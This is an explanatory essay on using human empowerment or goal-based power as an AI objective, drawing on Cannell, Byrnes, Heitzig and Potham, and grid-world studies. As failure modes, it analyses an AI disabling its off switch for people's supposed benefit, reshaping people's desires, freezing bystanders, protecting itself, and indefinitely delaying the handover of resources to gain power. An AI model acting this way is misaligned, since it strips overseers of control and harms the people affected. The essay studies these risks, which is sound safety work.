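In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that a selfish AGI and an altruistic one could be almost identical. Both would predict possible futures, find themselves and other agents in them, and estimate how much empowerment each agent would have. They would differ in whether they chose plans that increased their own empowerment or other people's. Cannell thinks the altruistic AGI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, because power helps with nearly every long-term goal.

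Byrnes objects in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that people want power mostly to get other things, such as love, beauty and fun. An AGI that valued only their power would not want them to give up any of it for those things. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to fewer places on vacation after having a child. People would not want an assistant that stopped them from having children.

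Byrnes also expects the AGI to change what people want. Friendship and trust usually help people get things done, so they roughly correlate with empowerment. A powerful optimizer would look for cases where they don't. If a system of automatic contracts coordinated people better than friendship did, the AGI could introduce the contracts and remove people's desire for friends. Those people might have more options, but Byrnes would still consider this a terrible outcome.

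Cannell replies that the AGI could use a learned model of human values for the near future and empowerment only for the distant future. It could also maximize people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, and ignore how they used it afterward. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would solve the specific problem of people never getting to use their power. But before 2048, the AGI would still have a reason to discourage any choice that left people with fewer options on that date, unless the model of their near-term values outweighed it.

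Cannell would try to stop the AGI from rewriting people's desires by conservatively defining the humanity it should empower, so that greatly altered people wouldn't count. This might work, but specifying which changes to a person are acceptable requires much of the knowledge about human values that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

Empowerment may be too vague a concept to extend this far. In a comment on Cannell's post, Byrnes asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and says he has no idea.

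### Counting the goals people could reach

A different measure starts from goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power by the goals that the person could achieve if they tried. The AI considers many possible goals $g$ and never guesses which one person $h$ actually has:

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(s,g)^2$$

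Here $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$, starting in state $s$, would achieve goal $g$ if they pursued it. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. If the person instead chooses which of two coins to toss, and the coins have four different results between them, they can get any given result only half the time. The sum is then $4 \times (\tfrac12)^2 = 1$, so their power is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Their empowerment is still 1 bit, because the result always reveals which coin they chose. The exponent of 2 makes the AI favor reliable control.

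The AI's estimate of $V_h$ accounts for habits, social norms and mistakes, so the AI can raise people's power by explaining things to them as well as by clearing obstacles. The AI also assumes that people plan for the worst thing it might do, unless it has ruled that out. For example, a cautious person won't rely on an unmarked button on a robot. If the robot commits to making coffee whenever someone presses the button, the person can reach one more goal, and the robot's reward rises. The AI therefore has an incentive to make promises about its own behavior.

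In a later paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive such a measure from explicit conditions and combine it across people. If $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, then the group's power is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a higher $\xi$ gives more weight to people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the score falls to 0.91, although the total is the same. And if one of the two equal people drops to 2 bits, no gain for the other, however large, can make up for it. An AI with this objective would have little reason to concentrate power in a few hands.

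Heitzig and Potham argue that corrigibility, meaning that people can correct or stop the AI, follows from this objective without a separate rule. A person who can redirect the AI can reach more goals than one who can't, so the AI would lose reward by ignoring instructions.

This argument works well for a pause button but less well for permanent shutdown. Suppose a helpful AI lets a person reach 63 goals, and a working off switch adds one more, having the AI off. The switch raises the person's power from 5.98 to 6 bits. But if switching the AI off would leave the person with only 8 reachable goals, their power would fall to 3 bits. On a simple average of the person's power after they use the switch or leave it alone, the switch lowers their expected power if the chance that they will use it is above about 0.8%. The AI would then have a reason to disable the switch for the person's sake. An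 AI that overrated its own usefulness would have the same reason, even though people need the switch most with an AI like that.

In his post, Cannell considers corrigibility useful only if the AI's objective is wrong, and unnecessary if human empowerment is the right objective. Designers can't be sure in advance that it is, so they would probably still want a separate safeguard for the off switch.

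### Where the measures disagree

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with goal-based power. In one example, they quantify the problem of irrelevant controls mentioned earlier. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A helper can connect the person's controls either to the goals or to a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals.

With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps. That makes $8^3$, or 512, distinguishable histories and 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't reach any goal. Connecting the goals instead would let the person reach all of them, but a helper that maximized the person's empowerment would still choose the board, because connecting the goals gives only 13 distinguishable histories and 3.70 bits.

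Researchers have also studied goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a person is equally likely to have either of two goals, and a machine delivers the intended one 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. If someone swaps the wires so that each request brings the other result, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. A reward based only on how clearly outcomes reflect people's intentions would be the same before and after the swap.

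The disagreement also appears in randomly generated environments, not just in examples built to show it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of them, and goal revelation and a score that rises with goal-based power did so in 41.8%. Chance agreement would be 2%, so the measures are clearly related, and in each pair the top state on the first measure usually ranked near the top on the second. The setup also made agreement more likely, since every outcome was a possible goal and none of the controls were scrambled.

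Goal-based power is the better target because it depends on whether people can get what they pursue, but it is only as good as the list of possible goals and the AI's model of human behavior. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures is a safe objective by itself. They suggest instead that auditors use records of a deployed system to check how much more often people achieve the goals they pursue than they would by chance.

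### Harm to bystanders

Most of this research involves one helper and one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant had no instructions to help. They trained assistants in small grid worlds with boxes and walls, then measured whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure below is the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

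| What the assistant could do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Goal-inferring assistants often froze the bystander, probably because its movements got in the user's way. The empowerment assistants had less reason to do this because they assumed the bystander would move at random when they calculated the user's options.

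The comparison with a random assistant makes the percentages hard to interpret. A random assistant blocks and freezes people by accident, so a bystander who did better with the trained assistant than with the random one might still have been better off with no assistant. The results do show that rewarding an assistant for one person's options does not protect anyone else, and that the choice of objective matters more as the assistant gains abilities.

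Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also caused the user to earn less reward. Heitzig and Potham's formula is a principled way to set such trade-offs, but the AI would need a model of what everyone affected could do, including people it had never encountered.

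Choosing whom to empower is also a political decision. Myers and colleagues point out that someone could use the method to empower a single favored person, or reverse the sign of the reward to build an agent that reduces a rival's options.

### Whether the helper needs options of its own

A helper can accidentally earn reward for its own options if its measure counts every possible outcome in a shared world. Suppose a leader is equally likely to end up in either of two places and a helper in any of eight. The variety of joint outcomes is 1 + 3 = 4 bits, of which 3 come from the helper. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead measure the variety that remains once the helper's actions are known, which leaves the leader's 1 bit. They suspect that the substitute measure used by Du and colleagues mixed the two, which may be why that helper sometimes blocked the corridor even with a long horizon.

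Rewarding an AI for human options instead of its own removes the direct reward for gaining power, but the AI still has an instrumental reason to seek it. A helper locked in a cupboard can't stand on the switch that opens a door for a human, so it has a reason to stay out of the cupboard. Cannell argues in his post that altruistic agents would also seek power for themselves at first. He thinks this is probably bad news, because selfish and altruistic AGIs would look alike early on, and he suggests testing them in simulated worlds and inspecting their reasoning. Heitzig and Potham likewise expect their AI to protect itself from harm and disempowerment.

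An AI rewarded for human options would gain reward from influence only where it helped people, so it wouldn't have a control drive in the strict sense. It would gain nothing from holding the key to an empty vault, and it would lose reward by taking power that people needed. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment would gain reward from both, regardless of what others lost.

In practice, the instrumental motive could be just as persistent. Unlike the coffee robot, whose job ends with the delivery, this AI might never finish, because people could always have more options. Suppose an AI controls a computing cluster. If it hands the cluster over now, people gain 1 bit of power every year from then on. If it first uses the cluster to improve itself for five years, they gain 2 bits every year after that. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, handing it over is worth 5 bits and waiting is worth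 3.3. With a factor of 0.9, the values are 10 and 11.8, so the more patient AI keeps the cluster. Five years later, the same calculation could favor waiting again.

An AI that kept postponing the handover would have nearly all the power while still pursuing its goal of maximizing people's future options. Heitzig and Potham's rule against inequality wouldn't directly prevent this, because it compares people with one another and has no term for the AI's own power. To limit that power, designers would need separate rules, for example ones that fix in advance what the AI may hold and when it must give it up.
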